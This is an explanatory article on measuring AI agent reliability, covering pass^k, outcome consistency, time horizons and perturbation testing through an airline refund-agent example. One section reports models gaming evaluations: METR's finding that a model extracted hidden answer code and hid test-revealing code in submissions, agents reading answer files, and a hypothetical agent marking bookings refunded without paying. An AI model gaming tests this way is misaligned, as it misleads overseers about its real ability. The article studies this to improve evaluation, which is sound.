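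Clearing the agent's memory also simplifies the statistics. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session and that its outcome doesn't affect the next. They warn that agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tool use break this assumption and need a different model. But the refund agent's conversations still share a database, so one bad record or outage can spoil many of them at once.

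The airline should also record which versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy the specification covers. Zhao recommends a separate version number for the scoring rules and the judge, because a stricter judge lowers the measured reliability of an agent that has not changed.

Some ambiguity will remain. "The correct amount" is clear for a refundable $320 ticket, but two experienced supervisors might disagree about what to refund a bereaved customer who missed a deadline by a day. Whether independent assessors can interpret such a specification the same way is, according to Zhao, an open research question. An airline can at least find the unclear parts of its own specification by giving two supervisors the same 50 conversations and asking each to mark the failures. Where they disagree, it can write a clearer rule or add the case to the handover list.

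### The same agent with a different mix of requests

Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of simple requests and 70% of disputed ones. If pₖ is the share of requests of type k and sₖ is the success rate on that type, the overall success rate is

S = Σₖ pₖsₖ.

If the agent succeeds on 98% of simple requests and 70% of disputed ones, and 10% of requests are disputed, its overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 95.2%. If the airline then tightens its rules on exceptions and customers start to argue, so that half the requests are disputed, the rate falls to 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 84%. The agent hasn't changed, but it now fails 160 customers in every thousand instead of 48.

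The mix of requests can also decide which agent is better. A rival that succeeds on 95% of simple requests and 90% of disputed ones would score 94.5% at the original mix and narrowly lose, but at an even mix it would score 92.5% and win easily. The two agents would tie if disputed requests made up about 13% of the total, so a fairly small error in the profile could lead the airline to buy the wrong one.

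Zhao cites real test scores from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed its estimated reliability. A plain weighted average of the two scores is 87% if 90% of the questions come from the first set, and 73% if they are split evenly. These mixes were also illustrative, because nobody had measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

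The idea is much older than language models. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, the airline can learn little from a long list of bugs fixed in the refund agent unless it knows how often customers ran into them.

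Zhao separates fault-finding, in which testers deliberately choose hard cases, from acceptance testing, which estimates how the system will perform in its expected use. One set of runs can serve both purposes if the tester corrects for how the cases were chosen. The airline might test 500 simple and 500 disputed requests to have enough of each. The raw pass rate would be about 84%, and weighting the two groups by their real frequencies would bring the estimate back to about 95%.

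### Where the frequencies come from

An airline that already handles refunds can count request types in its records. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a way to avoid reading too much into a short log. If mₖ of the M requests in the log are of type k, they put the expected share of that type between

mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s),

where s is the weight given to what the assessor might have believed beforehand, expressed as a number of imaginary requests. The lower bound assigns all the imaginary requests to other types and the upper bound assigns them all to type k. With s = 2 and two disputed requests in a log of 20, the range is 9% to 18%, which puts the agent's overall success rate between 93% and 95%. With 20 disputed requests in a log of 200, the range for the disputed share shrinks to between 10% and 11%.

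These ranges account for different prior beliefs but not for chance in which requests reached the log. For two in 20, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 32%, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

The log also has to contain the information that distinguishes the types. Tunctürk and colleagues, in their experiment on extracting chemical hazard statements from web pages, sorted substances by the number of statements in the official record. They point out that a company could not sort incoming requests this way, because it would need the answer first. "Disputed" has the same problem if the airline applies the label only after an argument has started. A usable definition would rely on the opening message or the booking history, for example an earlier refusal on the same ticket.

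### Why an unattended agent has to be more reliable

The airline could let the agent pay refunds itself, which Rabanser and colleagues call automation, or have it propose a decision for an employee to approve, which they call augmentation. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation.

If the agent fails on a share f of requests and the reviewer catches a share c of those failures, failures reach customers on a share f(1 − c) of requests. If the airline will tolerate one wrong outcome in a hundred, the agent may fail on up to 5% of requests when a reviewer catches 80% of failures, but on only 1% when there is no reviewer.

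In their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five Princeton University researchers told the US government that autonomous operation in areas such as critical infrastructure would probably require between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, or at most one failure in 1,000 to one in 100,000. In March 2026, they judged that no current agent came close. They advise setting thresholds by context, with stricter ones for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. They also consider ways to undo an action especially important for unattended agents, because nobody catches the error beforehand.

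Human reviewers may help least on the tasks where an agent is weakest. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues of several families of language models. In that study, models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers missed some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions.

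Suppose the refund reviewer catches 90% of failures on simple requests but only 50% on disputed ones. At the 90/10 mix, review cuts the failures that reach customers from 4.8% to about 1.7%. At the even mix, it cuts them from 16% to 7.6%, so the reviewer misses almost half of them. The post-review rates don't include correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Reviewers also need enough information to spot a failure. An employee whose screen shows only the customer's message and the proposed refund cannot tell that the agent skipped the identity check. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest treating a reviewer as one more component with its own probability of failure, although they did not test this. The five researchers who wrote to the US government call human-agent collaboration on multi-step tasks "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". An airline that relies on reviewers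 should therefore also measure how often they catch errors, for instance by adding known errors to their queue.

### How companies limit and check agents in practice

Most companies seem to have dealt with open-ended conditions by tightly limiting their agents' autonomy. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on fewer answers.

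Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One AI agent for insurance always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, and can make its own choices only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks.

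The interviewed teams also restricted what their agents could do. Some agents could read systems but not change them. One of these investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers, who decide what to do. Other agents had to pass rule-based checks before their changes took effect, or had only the access rights of the employee using them. Customer-facing agents often worked under tighter limits, including fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical steps. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, and interviewees said that mistakes there have less serious consequences and that help is readily available.

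Evaluation was much less formal. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rules. Many combined these methods. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people check its work. Some sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the confident ones.

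This is partly because many results are hard to verify. Programmers can compile and test an agent's code, but the insurance team learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Such a team cannot easily define the required end state, let alone count how often its agent reaches it.

The study supports the view that narrow conditions make agents usable, but it cannot prove it, because Pan and colleagues studied teams that had put an agent into use, without a comparison group of failed projects that might have been just as cautious. A limit of ten steps also does not show how often an agent fails within those steps. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, the survey respondents probably leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the data end in November 2025, before several generations of newer models. Pan and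 colleagues present the figures as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They are pursuing follow-up audits of deployed systems, which would not depend on developers' own accounts.

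## Repeating the same task, and lengthening it

Once the airline has decided what counts as a failure, it can measure how often its refund agent fails. The simplest way is to give the agent the same task several times, restoring the database before each run. Random sampling and server load can still make the runs end differently, so the airline needs a way to summarise mixed results.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

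Researchers use two statistics for this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p and the runs don't influence each other, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The tester calculates the figure for each task and averages the results across the set. When k is 1, both statistics equal accuracy.

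Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where one working program among several attempts is enough. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as refunds, where the customer gets a single decision. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@1 describes a typical single attempt, pass@k shows whether an agent can succeed when allowed to retry, and pass^k shows whether its success is reproducible.

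In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and words its messages differently in each run. The database and the right outcome stay the same, so pass^k reflects some variation in the conversation as well as in the agent's behavior. The best agent in the 2024 tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but researchers still use pass^k.

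### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from the runs. Suppose that n runs of a task produce c successes. If the tester picks k of those runs at random, the chance that all k are successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the estimate of pass^k for that task. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

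The refund agent from the first example approved the same valid request in three of five runs. Those five runs form ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain two approvals, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Nine pairs contain at least one approval, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%.

A tester could instead square the observed success rate of 60%, which gives 36%. This shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks run 20 times each, gives both formulas.

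The first formula is right on average, but it is very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework that tests agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too pessimistic, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

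With ten runs, the formula can produce only four values for pass^8: 0% for seven successes or fewer, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. Over many repetitions these estimates average out to the correct 17%, but a single estimate can be far off. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. A tester with ten runs of a single task should choose a much smaller k.

According to Bjarnason and colleagues, researchers often report only pass@1, too often base it on a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

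### Two agents with 60% accuracy

The two agents below are invented. Each faces the same 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success | Always solves the same 60 tasks and never the other 40 | Solves every task 60% of the time |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |

If the tester runs the 100 tasks once, both agents solve about 60. A second run reveals the difference, because Agent A solves the same 60 tasks again, whereas Agent B solves only about 36 tasks in both runs and fails about 16 in both.

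Agent A is the one the airline could use with restrictions. Suppose the 60 tasks it completes are all simple refunds and the 40 it fails are all pleas for exceptions or disputed charges. The airline can send simple refunds to the agent and the rest to staff. This works only if the airline can recognise difficult requests before the agent starts, and if the pattern holds for new requests of the same types. Rabanser and colleagues call such an agent "far more manageable" than one that succeeds 60% of the time on everything. Its developers also know which 40 tasks to investigate.

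Restricting Agent B in this way doesn't help, because there is no subset of tasks it does reliably. Agent B is better when something can easily check each attempt before it takes effect. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests could run it five times and get a working program 99% of the time. The airline can rarely do this with refunds, because it has no automatic way to tell a right decision from a wrong one. It could have Agent B propose approval or refusal five times and follow the majority, but if each proposal is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 68% of the time.

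Pass^5 measures whether an agent succeeds at the same task five times, but five customers usually bring five different requests. Agent A's pass^5 of 60% is therefore not its chance of serving five customers in a row. If their requests are drawn at random from a large pool with the same mix as these tasks, both agents have a 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, chance of handling all five successfully, which is the classical reliability R(5) from the first section. If the airline sends Agent A only the simple refunds, its chance rises to 100%, while Agent B's stays at 7.8%. Pass^k is a narrower measure than reliability, but it can reveal whether restricting an agent's work is likely to help.

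### Why a power of the average accuracy is misleading

Some testers take the average accuracy and raise it to the power k. This gives the right pass^k for Agent B, whose tasks all have the same success rate, and a badly wrong one for Agent A. When tasks differ, the average of the powers is larger than the power of the average. For k = 2 the relationship is exact:

pass^2 = (average p)² + variance of p across tasks.

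For Agent B the variance is zero and pass^2 is 36%. For Agent A it is 0.24, which brings pass^2 up to 60%.

Real agents fall between the two. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems such as planning and scheduling, reports three runs of an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent's average success rate on the 32 easy tasks was 39.6%. Cubing that rate gives an estimate of 6%, or two tasks, solved in all three runs, but the agent solved seven, or 22%. The same shortcut overstates the benefit of retries. It predicts that the agent would solve 78% of the easy tasks at least once, but the agent solved 56%. GPT-4o's results on τ-bench show the same gap for success in every run, since its measured pass^8 was just under 25% and 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

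Average accuracy alone therefore gives only a lower bound on pass^k, assuming that runs of the same task are independent. Measuring how far an agent's pass^k exceeds that bound requires repeating the tasks.

### A score for consistent outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. They start from the variance of a task's outcomes. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and p is the share of runs that succeed, the variance is p(1 − p). It is zero when all the runs agree, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half succeed and half fail. Their outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

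1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over its tasks.

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, as would the agent in the first section that denied every request. A high consistency score is good only when accuracy is also high, so the two scores should be reported together.

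The score is also too high for inconsistent agents when there are few runs. Agent B's long-run score is 0.04, but with five runs of each task its score would average about 0.23, because it would succeed at some tasks four or five times by luck. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

The preprint of the Princeton study used a different formula, which contained a mistake. The old formula, given on Princeton's *Methodology* web page, divides the sample variance of the runs by p(1 − p). The sample variance, a standard estimate of the variance in a wider population, equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 whenever the outcomes are mixed, whether the split is four to one or three to two. Subtracting 1.25 from 1 gives −0.25, which the software then raised to zero.

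As a result, every task with mixed outcomes scored zero, and the overall score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers independently spotted the error, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The corrected version compares the variance of the observed runs with the fixed maximum of 0.25. Both changes were necessary, because with the observed variance and the old denominator, the ratio would have been exactly 1 for every mixed task and the score would still have been zero. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with those in the final paper.

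### Consistent steps and consistent costs

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories in two ways. The first ignores order and looks at the mix of actions, meaning the share of a run's steps that each type of action makes up. If P and Q are the mixes in two runs and M is the average of the two, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

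½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ),

which is zero when the mixes are identical. The second method compares sequences. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divides by the length of the longer one. In both cases, the consistency score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs.

Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer, opens the booking, reads the fare conditions, looks up the payment method, pays the refund and updates the booking. In a second run, it looks up the payment method before it reads the fare conditions. The mix of actions is the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the six steps, so the second score is 0.67.

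The airline's policy allows both orders, so this low score is harmless. But an agent that skips the identity check in every run would score 1 on both measures. The scores measure how much the agent's route varies, not whether the route is acceptable.

An agent's resource use can also vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. For each type of resource, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and convert the result, x, into a score of e⁻ˣ. If four refund runs cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60 cents, the mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.37. The researchers' descriptions differ on whether the calculation covers all runs or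 only successful ones, which can change the score because failed runs can be unusually long or short.

An agent that helps people brainstorm is of little use if it offers the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent with several ways of solving a problem may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. They suggest that users who want variety leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score. An airline has reasons to keep it in the score, because auditors can review a familiar sequence of actions faster and engineers can reverse it more easily, but the measure should still allow for harmless changes of order.

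### How consistent current models are

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of the 26 airline tasks in the corrected set from τ-bench and each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They set the temperature to zero where providers allowed it, and acknowledge that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

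On Princeton's leaderboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 scored by an agent with 79.1% accuracy. Consistent success can account for at most 0.17 of the less accurate agent's score, so the rest comes from tasks it repeatedly fails. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, has 50.3% accuracy.

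Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order, which the researchers call "what but not when". On the leaderboard, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. Some gap is unavoidable, because runs with the same sequence always have the same mix, but not the reverse. The researchers nonetheless conclude that agents need steadier planning as well as better choices of action. Costs also varied, particularly on GAIA, where web pages and outside tools change the number of steps a question takes.

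Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. That plausibly explains why their trajectories vary. The formula for outcome consistency may explain part of the pattern in outcomes, because a small model that keeps failing the same tasks scores high. The researchers offer a similar explanation for why some models had more consistent outcomes on GAIA's harder questions. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, so a different one might change the ranking.

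### How errors add up over many steps

A refund takes a handful of steps, but some office work takes hundreds. The formula pⁿ for n requests in a row also applies to the n steps of one task, if the agent never recovers from an error and every step carries the same risk. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 15-step task 86% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would need about 99.9% reliability per step.

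If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its success rate on 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, the rate rises to about 90%. A developer can therefore raise the success rate on long tasks by making single steps more accurate or by adding checks that catch mistakes before later steps depend on them.

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse on retail tasks that required more changes to the database. They attributed 19% of the 36 failures they examined to requests with several parts. In one case, a customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. Such an agent may handle single requests well but leave longer ones partly finished.

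Doing a short task many times is different from doing one long task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, 500 refunds in a day are 500 repetitions of a short task if the agent starts each one afresh.

### Time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons describe how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long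 the agent takes. The agent is usually several times faster than the expert.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these results. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. One reason might be that a longer task contains more subtasks, and that failing any one of them ruins the whole. Each agent then has a half-life, much like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

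S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the task length from h to 2h halves the chance of success from 50% to 25%. Setting S(t) to 0.8 in the same formula gives an 80% horizon of h × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes.

A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, found it four to six times shorter.

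The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. These estimates are uncertain, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Even the bottom of that range would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, so these figures show the shape of the curve but shouldn't be read as the model's current score.

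### What differing difficulty does to the curve

Each task could still have a constant failure rate if some tasks are harder than others of the same length. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Averaging the two curves gives a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, which is 4.5 times shorter. The hard tasks lower the agent's average success rate on short work, while the easy ones raise it on long work. The combined curve therefore looks as if the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, although it is constant within every task.

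METR's own results show that tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so it behaved partly like Agent A and partly like Agent B. A company using GPT-5 for work of that length would need to find out which kind of task it had before relying on the 50% figure.

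Ord has since withdrawn his original hypothesis. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the time scale, and k is a shape parameter unrelated to the k in pass^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37. With k = 0.6, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, closer to the measured 27 minutes than Ord's original figure of 93.

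That conclusion may go too far, because the two-type example above would also produce an estimate below 1. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the type of curve that METR fits could come entirely from tasks with constant but differing failure rates, or entirely from tasks whose failure rates rise as they go on. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is less than a tenth, so its curve cannot show whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays the same during a task.

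### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, so pass^2 at one hour should equal the ordinary success rate at two hours. This holds even when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the risk falls during a task, pass^2 at one hour should match the success rate on tasks longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it should match the rate on tasks shorter than two hours.

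Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence that the risk falls for any model. In the older data, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. The newer data are less clear. They pointed to a rising risk for three of the five leading models that he could test in the same way, but for none of the ten models in another analysis that used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

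A rising risk would fit the idea that errors build on each other, but Zhao notes that it could also arise if difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that difficulty is distributed the same way at every task length, and the data cannot confirm either assumption. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding for this recent preprint, though Zhao says he checked the results himself.

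He also cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which compares the ordinary 50% horizon with the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time. The four-run horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. It would be four times shorter under a constant failure rate, and the two would be equal for an agent like A, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task. A related analysis that Zhao cites found that all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if outcomes did not depend on the task's difficulty.

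The most direct test is to lengthen one task without changing anything else about it. The airline could give its agent bookings for one, two, four and eight passengers, with a separate refund for each passenger, and run every version repeatedly. If the agent succeeds with one passenger 98% of the time and each additional passenger carries the same risk of failure, it should succeed with eight about 85% of the time. A much lower rate would suggest that errors build up or that the agent loses track. A higher rate might mean that most failures come from steps the agent performs only once, such as the identity check.

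The airline would learn more from this experiment than from a published time horizon, which covers mainly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord compares two curves that fit the existing data about equally well, and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He considers the relevant horizon for a company that needs 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

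### How the scoring rule changes the horizon

A time horizon also depends on which runs count as successes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass.

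The same set of runs gave three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting the cheating runs as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

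The Princeton team found a similar problem in its own tests. The file describing each GAIA task also contained the correct answer, and the agent could access the folder containing that file. Some agents also went straight to websites that carried copies of the answers. The researchers blocked access to these answers before producing the final results.

The refund agent could find shortcuts of the same kind. If the test checks only that a booking's status reads "refunded", the agent can pass by changing the status without paying anyone. If it did this every time, its accuracy, pass^k and outcome consistency would all be perfect. The airline can prevent this by also checking the payment record, and by having someone read a sample of the successful runs before it calculates any statistics.

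## Changing the wording, the data and the tools

Repeating a task under the same conditions shows how much an agent's results vary on their own. To learn how the agent handles change, the tester alters the wording, data or tools, checks that the right outcome is still the same, runs both versions of the task several times, and compares the results.

### Comparing end states

Software engineers have long used metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is hard to know in advance. They run the program on two related inputs and check that the outputs have the expected relationship. For example, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A if every road runs both ways.

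*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapts the method to agents. (The paper is dated January 2025 but appeared in January 2026.) Each test relation pairs a change to the request with the relationship the tester expects between the end states of the original and changed runs. Differences in the agent's steps or reply don't count. For the refund agent, "Can I get a refund for order #12345?" and "Please send back what I paid for 12345" should both end with the same $320 refund. A relation can also predict a difference. If the tester adds a second passenger on the same fare, the total refund should double.

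The method can save the airline a lot of work because nobody has to determine the right decision for each request. The airline could reword 1,000 old requests, run the agent on both versions of each, and look for pairs with different end states. At least one decision in each such pair must be wrong. But an agent that wrongly refuses both versions passes the comparison, so the airline still needs some tasks with known answers. Gupta's benchmark has a known end state for every task.

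### Changes that move the right outcome by accident

A small slip in rewording can change what the customer is asking for. "My trip is off" suggests that the customer has cancelled, while "My flight is off" could mean that the airline has. If the policy treats those cases differently, an agent that follows it would appear sensitive to wording.

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their software removed formatting and discarded very short results, but they describe no check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. One of their sample paraphrases, from a different style setting, changes "would like to depart after 11 AM" to "nothing before 11 AM please". If the only flight leaves at 10:30, an agent could reasonably offer it in response to the first request but not the second.

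Changes to data formats can also mislead an agent. Rabanser and colleagues changed the style of field names, turned 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM, and wrapped each response in an extra layer. They also renamed the inputs that tools expect, and translated them back before the call reached the database, so that only the agent saw the new names. These changes keep all the information, but converting 2026-04-03 to the American form 04/03/2026 makes the date ambiguous. A reader who expects the day first will take it for 4 March and may put the refund deadline a month too early. Their harshest setting, which they didn't use for the main results, abbreviates "basic economy" to "Y". Airlines commonly use that letter for full-fare economy, which often has more generous refund rules.

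The right outcome after a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. If the booking lookup times out once, the agent should try again and pay the refund as usual. If the lookup stays down, the airline's specification requires a handover to staff after three failed attempts, and the tester should count that handover as a success.

Payment timeouts need two tests, because the connection can drop before or after the payment goes through. Rabanser and colleagues, and Gupta, publish pseudocode in which a call that times out never reaches the tool, so an agent that retries without checking does no harm. To catch double payments, the airline would have to write a fault that makes the payment and then withholds the confirmation.

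Checking hundreds of altered tasks by hand is slow, so some researchers use a language model. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had a second model check that each altered task changed only one thing, kept the original goal, could still be solved and would run. They combined its results with automatic checks, such as whether the data still had a valid structure, and regenerated any task that failed. A language model can miss an ambiguity that another one introduced, so it would be sensible for a person to read a sample as well.

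### Separating the effect of a change from chance

The robustness ratio (accuracy after the change divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1) compares totals, so it can miss a large effect. Suppose an agent initially solves 80 of 100 tasks. After the change, it fails ten of those 80 and solves ten of the 20 it used to fail. It still solves 80, so the ratio is 1, even though the outcome changed for 20 tasks. Counting newly failed and newly solved tasks separately would reveal this.

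But such swaps can also occur without any change. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks and solves each of the other 40 half the time, so its accuracy is 80%. If the tester runs the original tasks twice, each of those 40 has a one-in-four chance of succeeding first and failing second, and the same chance of the reverse. On average, the tester will see ten tasks lost and ten gained, as in the example above, even though the wording is the same. If the agent always gave the same result on the same task, those 20 swaps would have to come from the change. The tester can only find out which kind of agent it is by running the original version repeatedly.

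A fair comparison therefore starts with the difference in success rate for each task, changed minus original, over several runs of each version. The tester averages these differences over the T tasks. If s is their standard deviation, the standard error of the average is

s / √T.

If each version of the variable agent above runs once on 100 tasks, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 9 percentage points in either direction (a 95% range). Running each version five times reduces this to about 4 points. Alternating the two versions also helps, so that a busy server or an unannounced model update affects both equally.

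Capping the ratio at 1 biases it downward. If the changed version scores higher by chance, the cap removes the gain, but if it scores lower by chance, the loss counts in full. With one run of each version, the variable agent would score about 0.98 on average for a change that has no effect on it, so a measured ratio of 0.98 is not evidence of a weakness. The ratio is also a poor guide to weak agents. On Rabanser's leaderboard, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores a perfect 1.00 for faults on Princeton's tracker.

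### How retries can make an agent look robust

Suppose a task takes ten tool calls, and each call independently fails 20% of the time. If a single failed call ruins the task, the agent completes it in about 11% of runs (0.8¹⁰).

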